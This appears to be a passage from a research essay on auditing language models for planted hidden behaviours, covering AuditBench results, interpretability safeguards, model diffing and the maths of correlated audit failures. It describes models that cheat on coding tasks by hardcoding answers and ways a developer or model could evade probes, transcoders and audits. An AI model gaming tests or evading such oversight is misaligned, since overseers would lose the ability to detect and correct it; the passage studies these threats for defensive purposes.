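These models had been trained only against questions and forced openings designed to extract a confession, not against the internal tools. The low success rates therefore show how the tools perform before anyone tries to game them. None of the tools was an attribution graph, so the results are only indirect evidence about graphs.

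The auditor often failed to use good evidence. One of its tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features much as a transcoder does. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In one version of a model that opposed AI regulation, the autoencoder's features led the auditor to ask about AI policy, and its success rate rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

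A bad tool can also make an audit worse. One tool was meant to make models more candid by adding a direction associated with honesty to their activations, but the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Real audits may be harder than these exercises. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

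### What each safeguard stops and costs

The easiest safeguard is to report how much influence the graph leaves out, since the tool already calculates it. This figure would reveal if a developer had hidden a large cause by pruning heavily. But graphs made in good faith can also leave out a lot, so the auditor needs figures from comparable models to judge whether a gap is unusual. Even then, a manipulator could keep a hidden cause within the normal range.

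Anchors outside the model's control, like the trusted sets used against web spam, stop someone from gaining influence with features that never affect the output. An attribution graph already has two such anchors, the auditor's prompt and the observed answer, but they do not protect the features in between. The auditor also has to choose an anchor that suits the question. In an incident investigation, the anchors include logs that the agents cannot edit.

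Ablation in the original model can expose decoys and features that exist only in the transcoder. It is less useful for proving that nothing else matters, because there are so many combinations to test. A graph with 55 nodes, like the one for the security group's acronym, contains 1,485 pairs and 26,235 groups of three, and a cause may be split across twenty nodes that are not in the graph. An auditor can test only a few groups chosen for a reason, such as all the features that respond to surnames, but must already suspect something to choose them.

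Using several independently trained extractors makes it harder to publish only the most flattering graph or to train a model against one known transcoder. The extractors should also differ in design, so that they don't all miss the same steps in the model's computation. The auditor has to learn how much the extractors can be expected to disagree about an honest model.

Training transcoders also takes computing power and time. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of online notes on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a single middle layer of a version saved during post-training. *Section 4a* of the same notes describes 24 hours of alignment testing before the model became available in Anthropic's internal agentic tools. A day is enough to run existing tools but probably not to train several new transcoders for a model of that size.

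Comparing a model with its version from before fine-tuning makes it harder to hide a new behaviour among existing ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces two ways to do this and tests them on AuditBench. One subtracts the old weights from the new ones and keeps only the dominant direction of the difference, which contains much of the planted behaviour. The other amplifies the differences between the two models' next-token scores, which can reveal words that fine-tuning has made more likely but that the model still almost never produces.

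Comparing a model with an earlier version cannot reveal a fault the earlier version already had, and an outside auditor can only make the comparison if the developer hands that version over. The auditor also has to distinguish a suspicious change from harmless ones, which was difficult in Singhal and Kumar's experiment with hidden hints. A manipulator could try to hide a planted behaviour by adding a large amount of harmless fine-tuning, though the AuditBench models do not include this case.

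Keeping an interpretability tool out of training and model selection preserves its value as a test, but the developer loses some of that value by using the tool's findings to choose or repair the next model. An outside auditor could keep its tool secret and report only whether the model passed or failed. This would make it harder for the developer to learn how to evade the tool, but also harder to fix the fault or challenge a mistaken result.

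In fairwashing experiments, selected samples made biased models look fair. Auditors can avoid such samples by choosing their own data, but developers do not always grant the access this requires. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

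METR had extensive private data when it reviewed another part of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Only METR's review challenged the company on such a point, but greater access may not be the reason, because the two reviews cover different questions. Still, an auditor who sees only the developer's own report can check the argument but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, which would mean giving up some confidentiality.

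The auditor also has to verify that customers get the model it examined. A hash of the weights can show that two files are identical, but the auditor needs separate evidence that the company's servers run that file. Systems with the same weights can also behave differently. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block some requests, so a hash of the weights would not distinguish them.

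### Whether several weak checks add up

Critics of relying on interpretability tools worry most about false confidence. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built around one way of training models could create false confidence, because a tool that works on easy targets may fail on harder ones. Even Henry, who wants more work on reading models' internals, accepts that finding no problems there could falsely reassure people. On this view, a weak check can be worse than none if it makes a developer less careful.

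The case for using the tools anyway is that a manipulator has to evade all of them at once. The altered model has to behave as before, keep its error nodes within the normal range, look harmless when analyzed with transcoders the manipulator has never seen, and pass ablation tests. Some earlier attacks became harder as requirements were added. Classifiers built to evade LIME failed against SHAP, and when Nanfack and colleagues attacked 30 circuits together, the connection scores changed less than when they attacked each circuit separately.

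Other attacks worked against several tools at once. Changes designed to fool one explainer of graph neural networks also disrupted three others, and training through a probe in one layer weakened the original probes in many other layers. Using several checks therefore gives less protection if they fail for the same reasons.

Suppose that each of three checks misses 30% of bad models. If the misses are independent, the share of bad models that pass all three is

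0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

Now suppose that 20% of bad models evade every check for a shared reason, such as representing a concept in a form that none of the tools can read. If each check also misses an eighth of the remaining bad models, it still misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30% overall. But the share that passes all three is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%

Tested one at a time, the checks look equally good in both cases, but bad models are more than seven times as likely to pass all of them in the second. Adding checks also flags more good models. If each of three checks wrongly flags 5% of good models, independently of the others, about 14% of good models will fail at least one.

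AuditBench provides some evidence that different methods find different faults. One tool gave the auditor summaries of conversations between the model and a separate program, Petri. With these summaries, the auditor identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified models with a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The auditor had relied too much on the summaries and explored less on its own. Running separate audits with different tools and then combining their findings might keep the benefit without this distraction.

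A developer that cites several checks its model has passed should also report how often all of them miss the same planted fault. Testing the checks on the AuditBench models could give a first estimate, but it would probably be too low unless someone first trained the models to evade the checks.
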